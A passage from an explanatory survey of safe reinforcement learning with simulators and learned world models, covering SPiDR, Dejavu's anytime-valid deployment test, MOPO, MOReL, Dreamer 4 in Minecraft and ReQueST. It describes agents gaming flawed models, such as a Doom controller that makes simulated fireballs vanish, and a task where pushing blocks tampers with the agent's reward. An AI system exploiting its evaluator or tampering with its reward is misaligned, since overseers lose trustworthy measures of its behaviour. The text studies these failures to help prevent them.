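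The theorem does not show at which λ the penalty becomes too small, so the designer has to rely on measurements to decide when to stop lowering λ. Each measurement means running a policy that might exceed the limit. Tangri and Calliess followed a similar recipe when they compared SPiDR with their own method on three simulated tasks. The recipe gave starting values of 7, 0.66 and 120, which they tuned to 0.1, 0.1 and 5 through trials in the environment that stood in for the real one. In the third task, no policy could have met the penalised limit at the starting value.

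### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two physical machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step when any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme movements can make its legs collide. The researchers ran each policy for five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, and repeated training with five random seeds in both experiments.

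SPiDR's policies stayed within the cost limit on both machines. Plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. On the car it also earned less reward, because its faster policies tended to overshoot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when they moved from simulation to the real robot. SPiDR also met the limit on the Go1 when the experimenters used PPO as the underlying learning algorithm.

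RAMU, a robust method, followed the commands on the Go1 in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. The comparison has limited value because RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator. RAMU might do better with domain randomisation, according to As and colleagues themselves.

A simpler alternative is to keep the cost unchanged and lower the limit during training. On the race car, lowering the simulated limit to 7.5 or 0 reduced the real cost, but not enough to meet the real limit. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint. A lower limit also applies the same extra caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty is highest where the simulators' predictions differ most.

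In six further tasks, a second simulator stood in for the real environment. SPiDR met the limit in all six, while domain randomisation and training in a single simulator met it in none. Five of the test environments differed from the training simulators in quantities such as mass, friction or the length of a pole. In the sixth task, a simulated race car, the training simulator ignored the forces between tyre and ground, and the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit in that task.

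These experiments are good evidence that the penalty works once someone has tuned it. They are weaker evidence that a policy will be safe the first time it runs on a real machine, because As and colleagues refined λ on the same two machines they used in the experiments.

### Testing a finished policy in simulation

A designer can also test the finished policy. Curcio and colleagues do this in simulation, using random scenarios that each consist of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. If the policy breaks a constraint in a scenario, they add that scenario to the training set and train again. If it passes enough new scenarios without a failure, they certify it. For example, 299 passes in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios.

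They then enlarge the region of starting states and repeat the process. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, the final region was about 224 times as large as the one that a control-theoretic method could certify. Their policies also transferred to a physical quadrotor, but the certificate applies only to the simulated scenarios. It does not guarantee a maximum failure rate in a real room, where draughts may differ.

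### Judging a policy from another policy's runs

Dejavu tests a candidate policy on data from the real environment. Tangri and Calliess designed it for a system that already runs on a known-safe policy, such as an older controller, which a candidate from a simulator might replace. All the test data comes from runs of the known-safe policy, and the candidate doesn't act in the real environment until it has passed.

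Importance sampling makes this possible by reweighting data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. Suppose a robot comes to a junction where a left turn has a cost of 0 and a right turn has a cost of 10. The known-safe policy turns right in 20 per cent of runs, so its expected cost is 2. The candidate would turn right in 50 per cent. Each recorded right turn therefore counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and each left turn 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The weighted average cost is 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5, which is the candidate's expected cost, calculated without running the candidate on the robot.

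In a longer run, the weight of each step is the probability that the candidate would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the known-safe policy would take it. Dejavu multiplies the cost of the current step by the product of the weights of all steps so far.

The calculation needs no model of the environment, so a bad simulator cannot invalidate the test. The probability of a whole run depends on the policy's choices and on how the floor, the motors and everything else respond. Those responses contribute the same factor under both policies, so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other.

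The known-safe policy must sometimes take the actions that the candidate would take. In the corridor, a policy that always chooses the recorded safe action yields no data on the other action, so Dejavu could not certify a candidate that would take it, even if it were a harmless shortcut.

Long runs create another problem because the weights multiply across steps. The estimate is still correct on average, but it may depend on a handful of runs. If the weight is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the product is about 117, and the final step of that run counts as much as the final steps of 117 ordinary runs. If the weight is 0.9 at each step, the product is about 0.005, and the final step hardly counts.

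Tangri and Calliess deal with this in two ways. During training, they penalise the candidate for departing from the known-safe policy, which keeps the weights close to 1. They also cap the product of the weights, at about 2.7 in their experiments. If every weight were 1.1, the product would reach the cap at the eleventh step.

### A test that allows constant checking

The reweighted average is only an estimate, so Dejavu computes an upper bound on the candidate's cost and deploys the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. An ordinary confidence bound assumes the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. If the tester instead checks after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks good, a 5 per cent error rate at each check can lead to a far higher overall error rate, because each check is another chance to get a good result by luck.

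An anytime-valid test solves this problem by using a bound that holds at every sample size at once with a stated probability. The tester can therefore check the data as often as they like and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

Dejavu's version works like a series of bets that the candidate is safe. It scales the weighted cost of each run to a number Y between 0 and 1, and scales the cost limit in the same way to a number m. The tester starts with a capital of 1. After each run, the capital is multiplied by

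1 + b × (m − Y)

where b is the stake, which the tester must set before seeing the run. Runs that cost less than the limit raise the capital, and runs that cost more lower it.

If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, these bets are at best fair, so the expected capital never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 if the candidate is unsafe, however long the tester continues. Dejavu deploys the candidate once the capital reaches 1/α. This is equivalent to waiting until the upper bound falls to the limit, with an allowance for costs that might arise after a recording ends.

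### Sharing out the allowed error

A system in long-term use may receive many updates. If each test had the same chance of letting an unsafe policy through, the chances would add up until the overall guarantee was worthless. Dejavu therefore sets one error budget for its entire lifetime and divides it into shrinking portions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. With a budget of 0.075, the first three portions are 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625, and the total never exceeds 0.075.

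Each portion covers a series of tests against the same known-safe policy. In the first series, the first candidate gets half of the portion, 0.01875, and the other half is reserved for later candidates in case the first fails. If a candidate is refused, the next one can use the same recordings, which saves a lot of data.

When a candidate passes its test, it becomes the new known-safe policy, and Dejavu starts a new set of recordings. That test's error allowance carries over to the next series. This is legitimate because a safe promotion uses none of the allowance, while an unsafe one has already broken the lifetime guarantee, which later tests cannot break again. If the first candidate passes, the second series starts with an allowance of about 0.027, more than the first candidate had.

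The experiments allow separately for a chance of up to 2.5 per cent that the starting policy was unsafe to begin with. If the assumptions hold, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that Dejavu ever deploys a policy whose expected cost is above the limit.

The candidate must also be independent of the recordings used to test it. Engineers may correct the simulator with data from earlier known-safe policies, but they cannot use data or test results from the current known-safe policy to train or choose a candidate. This rules out the most natural response to a refusal, which is to use the latest real data to correct the simulator.

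### What a poor simulator costs

A poor simulator makes Dejavu slower and more wasteful. The number of runs a test needs depends on the candidate's slack, roughly the gap between the cost limit and the candidate's real expected cost. Halving the slack requires about four times as many runs if the main problem is that weighted costs vary widely between runs, and about twice as many if it is the wide range of possible weighted costs.

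An optimistic simulator underestimates cost, so training in it produces candidates with little or no slack. Tangri and Calliess use the simulation lemma to show that the slack is at least the difference between the real limit and the limit used in simulation, minus the sim-to-real gap and the allowance for late costs. A designer who doubts the simulator can therefore train with a lower limit. If the simulator is so inaccurate that every candidate is unsafe, Dejavu will most likely reject them all and keep using the known-safe policy.

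Even a perfect candidate needs a lot of data to pass. One of the experiments has runs of 1,000 steps, a cost limit of 5 and a maximum weighted cost of 272 per run. If every recorded run had zero cost, the capital would still grow by less than 1 per cent per run, and the first candidate would need about 430 runs to pass. If the cap on the weights were 117 instead of 2.7, it would need about 18,700 runs, which is more than the experiment's entire data budget, so a low cap is hard to avoid.

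### Dejavu against SPiDR, CPO and HCPI

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three tasks. Each task had a deliberately optimistic training simulator and a second simulator that stood in for the real environment.

- In HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot incurs a cost when it goes faster than 3.21 metres per second. Its "real" motors are 10 to 30 per cent stronger than the simulated ones.
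- In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazardous areas. In the "real" version, it also responds to each action one step late.
- In IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid of 16 tiles, some of them icy. The success setting for its moves is 0.5 in the simulator and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the "real" version.

The comparison also included two older methods. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) learns directly in the real environment and bounds how far each update can exceed the cost limit, so every policy may still exceed it somewhat. HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement) tests candidates on reweighted runs, as Dejavu does, but has no simulator. It uses a fifth of its real runs to propose a candidate and the rest to test it. The amount of data per test is fixed, and the chance of an unsafe deployment grows with the number of tests.

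| Method | Real data | Result over 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Full budget | Highest reward, but often deployed policies above the cost limit |
| HCPI | Nearly full budget | Safe, with hardly any improvement |
| SPiDR | None, apart from tuning | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| Dejavu | 80 to 96 per cent of the budget | Kept to its promised error rate, with the highest reward of the safe methods |

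Dejavu's result against HCPI is more convincing than its result against SPiDR, because Dejavu and HCPI both rely on reweighted real data and Dejavu performed much better with it. The comparison with SPiDR is harder to judge. SPiDR's runs used no real data, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its λ for each task in the "real" environment and did not count those trials. Dejavu's two most important settings came from a separate benchmark, and it then used an average of 9.6 million real steps in HalfCheetahVelocity and 8.7 million in PointGoal.

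A robot that takes 50 steps a second would need about 53 hours to record 9.6 million steps. A chemical plant that adjusts its controls once a minute would need 18 years, which makes the method impractical for a single plant. The known-safe policy can do its normal work during recording, so collecting the data may take little extra effort for a fleet of delivery robots.

Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the promised error rate of 10 per cent. Even if none of the 20 runs had deployed an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

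### When the cap on the weights takes effect

Dejavu's proof assumes that the product of the weights never reaches the cap. If it does, the cap removes part of the weight and the test underestimates the candidate's cost, so an unsafe candidate could pass. Tangri and Calliess measure the average share of the weight that remains after capping, which would be exactly 1 if the assumption held. It was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three tasks, so the assumption did not strictly hold in any of them.

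They also prove a limit on the resulting error. It is largest if the removed weight belonged entirely to steps with the maximum cost. If we suppose that the share was the same at every step, the limit comes to:

| Task | Cost limit | Share of weight kept | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| PointGoal | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

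The real errors were probably much smaller. If the removed weight had nothing to do with cost, for example, the test in HalfCheetahVelocity would have underestimated the candidate's cost by a fifth. Tangri and Calliess also used separate runs to check every policy that Dejavu deployed, and the results were consistent with the promised error rate. But those checks are experimental evidence, and the theorem does not cover the experiments as they ran. A test that allowed for the largest possible error could not have approved any candidate in the first task.

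A designer can monitor the share of weight kept, but it is harder to check that the runs are independent and that the environment doesn't change. Recordings that a delivery robot makes in summer do not show how a candidate will behave on icy pavements. A passed test also does not cover later changes, such as worn tyres.

### Using the two methods together

Dejavu accepts candidates from any training method, and Tangri and Calliess suggest SPiDR as one possible source. SPiDR's caution could give the candidates more slack, so they pass with less real data. It could also make them behave so differently from the known-safe policy that their weights often reach the cap. The experiments did not test this combination.

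A new machine may start without a known-safe policy. SPiDR can then supply a first policy, and the same betting test can check it on its own real runs, without reweighting. During those first runs, the machine's safety depends on SPiDR's penalty and the designer's choice of λ.

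## Doom and Minecraft agents trained entirely inside a learned model

SPiDR and Dejavu both start from a simulator that engineers wrote. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained an agent for the shooting game Doom inside a world model learned from recordings of the game. Doom is also a program that anyone can restart, but in their experiment it stands in for the real world.

### The Doom agent

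The player stands in a room while monsters at the far end shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The agent has three components:

- V, for vision, compresses each screen image into 64 numbers.
- M, for memory, is a neural network that keeps a running summary of the game so far. Given V's numbers and an action, it predicts a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers, and whether the player is about to die.
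- C, the controller, is the policy. It computes each action as a weighted sum of V's numbers and M's summary, and has only 1,088 adjustable weights.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy in the real game and trained V and M on them. They then trained C inside M instead of the game. At each step the computer drew the next 64 numbers from M's prediction, C chose an action, and M predicted what followed. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of weights for C and favoured those that survived longest in the model. C played the real game only after this training was finished.

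In early experiments, C learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some runs. In others, a fireball began to form and C's movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. C also had access to M's internal summary, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the memory of a game engine instead of only the screen. This access made M's weaknesses easier to find.

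They countered this by making the model more random, using a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, the computer nearly always picks the outcome that M predicts is most likely. Raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely outcomes more often. The table gives the mean scores of policies trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature in training | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
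|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

The policies trained at the two lowest temperatures get almost perfect scores in the model but score slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10 the model is so predictable that its monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. Nearly every policy then gets a perfect score, so the scores can't guide training. At higher temperatures the monsters shoot again, and tricks that exploit the model's flaws become unreliable. Beyond 1.15 the model becomes too hard to learn in, and the real score falls. But the policy trained at 1.30 is more consistent, with a standard deviation of 139 in its real scores compared with 556 at 1.15, so a designer who mainly wants to avoid very bad runs might prefer it.

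Ha and Schmidhuber could not use scores in the model to choose the temperature, because the policy that scored highest there performed worst in the real game. They had to compare the policies in the real game, where failure does no damage.

### Why training finds the model's errors

Model exploitation can occur even when the model's errors average zero. Suppose 1,000 policies would each survive 200 steps in reality, and the model's estimates have independent, zero-mean, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100 steps. The highest estimate will typically be about 524 steps. With 10 policies it would be about 354, and with a million about 686. An optimiser that picks the highest estimate selects the policy the model most overestimates, and searching more policies makes the overestimate larger.

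Errors that vary randomly between rollouts are less of a problem. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward noise that averages zero does not bias the updates of REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, and that its effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. But a movement that reliably extinguishes fireballs earns the same false reward every time, and more rollouts only make training more likely to discover it.

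*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. By this definition, a model that overstates every policy's score by 100 steps is not exploitable, because the ranking stays the same.

A model can rank policies correctly by cost and still make one that exceeds the cost limit appear to meet it. If the model underestimates every policy's cost by 3, the ranking is still correct, but a policy with a real cost of 7 has a modelled cost of 4 and appears to meet a limit of 5.

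### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The standard remedy is pessimism. Two papers from 2020 developed it for offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, change the reward for each imagined step to

penalised reward = r(s,a) − λ × u(s,a)

where r(s,a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u(s,a) is an estimate of how wrong the model may be there, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

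The proof follows the same route as the simulation lemma, with reward in place of cost. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and λ = γ × r_max/(1-γ), the penalty at each step is at least as large as the false reward that the model's error can create. Adding up the steps gives

real expected reward ≥ penalised expected reward in the model

This bound holds for every policy at once, including the one that training selects, however thorough the search. It requires u(s,a) to be at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, including those missing from the recordings. In the corridor, if the model predicts that a destructive action moves the machine forward, u must be 1 for that action.

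Yu and colleagues also bound the reward lost to pessimism. The learned policy's return falls short of any other policy's by at most 2λ times the u that the other policy accumulates in the model, with later steps discounted. For example, suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the other policy has u = 0.001 at every step. Then λ is 99, the accumulated u is 0.1, and the shortfall is at most 19.8 out of a possible 100. The model is usually most accurate for the behaviour it was trained on, so the learned policy should not do much worse than the policy that made the recordings.

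Nobody knows how to compute a u that is certain to meet the condition. MOPO trains several neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and uses the largest standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the designer to choose. Like SPiDR's penalty, the predicted standard deviation includes ordinary chance. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods typically measure the disagreement between networks instead, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty.

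*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a sharp boundary between "known" and "unknown" state-action pairs. If the agent reaches an unknown pair, the imagined run moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays for ever and receives the lowest possible reward at every step.

The guarantee is again a lower bound, but an approximate one. It assumes that the model has the right starting states, that for every known action it puts at most a share α of the probability on the wrong outcomes, and that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. A policy's real value is then at least its value in the pessimistic model minus 2γ × R_max × α/(1-γ)². With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the subtracted term is 19.8, while policy values can range from −100 to 100.

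In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats an action as known if no two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The four networks can all make the same mistake, like the five models of the corridor, and the guarantee then fails.

Both bounds are on reward, but a designer with a cost limit needs an upper bound on cost. Adding the penalty to the cost can give one under similar conditions. SPiDR does this with its randomised simulators.

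### Tests of the penalty on simulated robots

Kidambi and colleagues trained policies for four simulated walking and hopping robots, with and without the pessimistic boundary. Without it, the policies improved at first, but in three of the four tasks their real performance could collapse after a few hundred updates. With it, the policies improved steadily, and their score in the pessimistic model never rose far above their real score. The theory predicts this behaviour, although the experiment's threshold does not satisfy the theory's condition.

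Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recordings, using a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of them. The exception was a hopping robot with recordings made partly by an expert policy. On that set, MOPO scored 23.7, the same method without a penalty scored 56.0, MOReL scored 108.7, and a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9. The theoretical assurance that MOPO should roughly match the recorded behaviour does not carry over to the penalty it uses in practice.

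A pessimistic learner can still find behaviour that its recordings don't contain. In another test, the recordings showed a two-legged robot running, and the learner had to make it jump. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 at jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, and the version without a penalty scored 2,971.

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent inside a model of a much larger game, Minecraft. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play from recordings alone. To obtain a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and make an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. People who know the game need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get one.

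OpenAI collected the recordings for an earlier agent called VPT. They contain 2,541 hours of play by contractors, with the screen images, the players' actions and a log of events such as crafting a tool.

The world model has two billion parameters. One part compresses each image, and the other predicts the next compressed image from the actions and the last 9.6 seconds of play. The second part turns random noise into each prediction in four passes. Small errors accumulate over long rollouts because each prediction builds on earlier ones. Hafner and colleagues reduced these errors by training the network to output the clean image directly instead of a correction to the noisy one. On a standard measure of video error, the complete design scored 57, compared with 124 when they trained the network to output corrections and 306 for the basic design. It also ran at 21 images per second on a single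 graphics processor, up from 0.8 for the basic design.

To test the model, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model. When a player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built soon appeared. A policy rewarded for building could exploit such an error by placing a few blocks and letting the model add the rest.

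Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the recordings.
2. The network gains outputs for actions and rewards. For each of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, the policy learns to imitate players who completed it, and the reward output learns to recognise success. Imitation of this kind is known as behavioural cloning.
3. The policy practises on imagined rollouts that begin from recorded situations. Actions that lead to better results than expected become more likely, and the others become less likely. The world model no longer changes.

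Dreamer 4 has no penalty for uncertainty, but other design choices make it harder for the policy to exploit the model's errors. In the third phase, a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the imitated behaviour, where the model has the most data. Dreamer 4 also trains the model's predictions on a representative sample of play, without the extra successful clips used for imitation, because those clips would have made the predictions too optimistic. The predictions also cannot depend on the current task, so an instruction to find diamonds does not make the model predict more of them.

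### How often Dreamer 4 succeeded

Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 hour-long episodes in new, randomly generated worlds. All the agents in the table except VPT followed a fixed list of subtasks that the researchers had written. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
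| VPT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Behavioural cloning from scratch | 86.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Behavioural cloning from Gemma 3 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Behavioural cloning from the world model | 97.3 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Starting from Gemma 3, a general model for images and text, helped, but starting from the world model helped more. This suggests that a network learns much of what it needs to play the game by learning to predict it.

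The agents in the last two rows differ only in the third phase, so comparing them shows the effect of practice inside the model. Practice made little difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the average time for successful runs from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. These figures are better evidence than the diamonds, which Dreamer 4 found in only seven episodes, although it was the first agent to find any without practising in the game.

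VPT is a weaker comparison because it received no list of subtasks. OpenAI trained it to imitate 270,000 hours of web video, using a program to infer the players' actions. Dreamer 4 did far better with about a hundredth of the data, but much of its advantage may come from the list. Behavioural cloning from scratch obtained a stone pickaxe in 53.8 per cent of episodes with the list and 8.8 per cent without it.

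Other agents find diamonds after practising in the game itself. A later version of VPT found them after 194,000 hours of play, and Dreamer 3, which had simpler controls for crafting, after 1,400 hours. A single physical robot would take 22 years to get as much practice as VPT and 58 days to get as much as Dreamer 3, and it would make its mistakes on real objects.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how many recorded actions the model needs. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it kept 85 per cent of the benefit of action data on one measure of accuracy and all of it on another. This could help with machines that have plenty of video but few control logs. But the video still has to cover the relevant situations. A model trained without video of the Nether, an underworld full of lava, predicted that region poorly.

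### No accidents in training, no proof for deployment

Dreamer 4 caused no violations in the real environment during training because the agent never acted in the game while it was learning. A robot trained the same way would cause no damage until its first real run.

The claim does not cover the recordings. In the Doom experiment, a random policy produced them. It survived an average of 210 steps out of a possible 2,100, so nearly all of the 10,000 recorded runs must have ended in the player's death. Dreamer 4's recordings come from people playing a harmless game. For a physical machine, somebody has to record accidents or near-accidents, or the model will have little basis for predicting them.

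Hafner and colleagues do not show that Dreamer 4 is safe or reliable enough to deploy. It has no cost limit, although SafeDreamer adds one to an earlier version of the method. The tests of Dreamer 4 measured success and speed but not harm, and the agent failed to make an iron pickaxe in 71 per cent of episodes.

The bounds discussed earlier would not fill this gap. With an error of one thousandth per step, Lobel and Parr's argument would guarantee an overlap of only about 4 in 100 billion over the 24,000 steps of a typical diamond run.

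The model's short memory is a more concrete concern, because a pool of lava that left the screen ten seconds ago may no longer affect its predictions. Hafner and colleagues say the model is far from a full copy of the game. They also trained a version on recordings of a robot arm. People could steer the imagined arm to pick up objects, but the researchers did not train a policy in this version and run that policy on the physical arm.

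### Measuring and limiting exploitation in 2026

A simple check for exploitation is to compare the reward the model predicts with the reward the policy earns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this for a planner that swings up a simulated two-link pendulum, and reports small differences over ten test runs for each of three trained agents. It attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to grow. It reports the comparison for only this task, and notes that its models of other tasks may be less accurate.

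In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues remove suspicious rollouts before the policy can learn from them. They train several small networks alongside a Dreamer-type model and measure how much the networks disagree at each imagined step. They flag a step if disagreement is unusually high compared with the recent average for that step, and discard the whole rollout if too many steps are flagged. Most rollouts from a model that is equally unreliable everywhere would therefore pass.

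In a driving simulator, an agent trained with this method earned a reward of 476, compared with 375 for the earlier agent DreamerV3, and drove 28 per cent further. Its "crash intensity" was also 25 per cent higher. Better imagined data improved the agent's performance on the rewarded task but did not reduce crashes. The method also rewards the agent for visiting states where the networks' predictions differ. This helps it collect useful data, but on a real road it would encourage exploration that a safety engineer wants to prevent.

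The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends independent physical tests, fresh real data and caution about uncertain predictions, instead of judging a policy only by its imagined reward. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) illustrates why with a policy that learned a battle game for two teams of five heroes inside a world model. The policy gradually stopped fighting during training. In real games its kills, deaths and wins fell together, but no measurement inside the model showed the decline.

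To fix this, the researchers kept retraining the world model on the policy's newest real games, which corrected the model in the situations that the policy reached. They also penalised the policy for moving away from the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new candidate won real games with fresh random seeds. The final policy won 70 per cent of its real games on one of the two sides. The replacement rule resembles Dejavu's, except that an untested candidate has to play the real games itself. Finding a model's errors by losing a few matches does little harm, but finding them the same way with a driverless car would risk crashes in traffic.

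## How ReQueST learns what is unsafe from imagined trajectories

The methods described so far that respect a cost limit all start from a cost written as a formula. For SPiDR's four-legged robot, the cost was 1 for every step with a joint near the end of its range. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a formula. The designer of a robot that loads a dishwasher would have to define, in terms of camera pixels, every way of breaking a plate or injuring a bystander. An ordinary learner also has to visit a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous.

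*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which uses human feedback to address both problems. A world model generates short clips of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and a person rates what happens in them. These ratings train a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would score a situation. The agent then plans with both models.

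### Choosing which clips to show

In the original version, the person labels every step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral, and each label has a fixed reward. In one task these rewards were 1, −10 and 0. If the reward model gives a step a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and a 90 per cent chance of being neutral, the predicted reward is therefore −1.

Random clips waste the person's time, because most of them show nothing of interest. ReQueST instead searches for the clip τ that maximises

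J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful a rating would be, p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives to the clip, and λ controls how realistic the clip has to be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, which favour different clips:

- Clips with a high predicted reward. If the reward model wrongly approves of something, the person can correct it.
- Clips with a low predicted reward. These supply examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary runs.
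- Clips on which several reward models disagree. MOReL uses disagreement to keep the agent away from a situation, whereas ReQueST uses it to decide what to ask.
- Clips that differ from those the person has already rated.

The search for high predicted reward deliberately exploits the reward model to find errors that the planner would otherwise exploit after deployment. In one navigation task, the first recorded runs led up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted that going further in that direction would earn even more reward. The search produced queries in the far corner, the user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared.

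The same task contained a trap. The agent started in one corner of the map during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, during the test. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Agents that could get feedback only on states they had reached in training never learned about the trap, and 75 per cent of their test runs ended in it.

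This result depended on very favourable conditions. Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of the agent's motion by hand, and each query could place the agent anywhere on the map. A program that knew the true rewards replaced the human user. When the agent started the test from the same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives.

### Apples, a cliff edge and two red blocks

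In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a learned world model in a more complicated setting. The agent sees a simulated arena in first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels. Its task is to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. A run lasts up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

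There are two tasks, each with three sizes of arena:

- Cliff edge. The arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off. A fall counts as unsafe and ends the run.
- Dangerous blocks. The environment communicates rewards through the distance between two red blocks. At about one metre the reward is 0, and each further metre adds 1. An agent that pushes a block can therefore change its own reward, which is a form of reward tampering. Touching a block counts as unsafe.

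Twenty contractors recorded about 15,000 runs in 160 person-hours. They were told to explore as widely as possible without falling or touching a block. They did not have to eat apples in every run, because the recordings were needed only to train the world model on how the arena works. Rahtz and colleagues trained the model to predict images up to 150 steps ahead, so that long clips would stay coherent.

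Contractors rated the clips by using the mouse to draw a reward sketch, a curve that gave each moment a score between −1 and 1. The score rose as the agent approached an apple and was 0 when no apple was visible. If the agent came too close to an edge or a block, the contractor had to drop the curve to −1 immediately, even if an apple was nearby.

The first round used 500 clips generated from random actions and took one contractor eight hours. In the second round, the computer adjusted the actions to make the predicted reward as high as possible in 100 clips and as low as possible in another 100. A contractor rated these 200 clips in two hours. These times may be too low, since Rahtz and colleagues also give about 90 seconds per sketch, which would add up to 17.5 hours for all 700 clips.

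The finished agent uses model predictive control, a method that plans a short way ahead, acts, and plans again:

1. The computer draws 128 random action sequences of 100 steps. Each one turns in one direction for a while and then goes straight ahead.
2. The world model predicts the images that would follow, and the reward model scores them, with a discount of 0.99 per step.
3. The agent carries out the first 50 actions of the best sequence and then repeats the procedure.

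Planning for a 15-second run took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, which is 60 times too slow for a robot that has to act in real time.

### Results in the two tasks

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with R2D2, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a world model. R2D2 received the true reward of 1 for each apple and a penalty of 1 for each fall. The table gives the results for the cliff edge task.

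| Agent | Falls in the real environment | Apples eaten, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 3 to 20 times fewer than R2D2 in training | 2 |
| R2D2 | More than 900 in training, even in the best case | 3 |
| Random actions | In about half of test runs | 1 |

R2D2 fell more than 900 times. ReQueST reduced falls in training by a factor of at most 20, so it still had at least 45, all of them mistakes by the contractors who recorded the exploratory runs. Rahtz and colleagues did not try very hard to prevent these mistakes. They argue that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero, because the deployed agent makes few errors.

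The comparison shows that ReQueST has a clear advantage over unrestricted trial and error, but the experiment did not test it against algorithms with a cost limit, such as CPO. R2D2's penalty for a fall was also only as large as the reward for one apple. Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of 5 and 10, but training failed to converge.

The count of falls also leaves out the runs in the "real" environment that Rahtz and colleagues used to choose the reward model's settings. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application, a problem that SPiDR's λ also raised. They would have preferred to test agents inside the world model, but its predictions did not stay coherent or accurate enough over a whole run.

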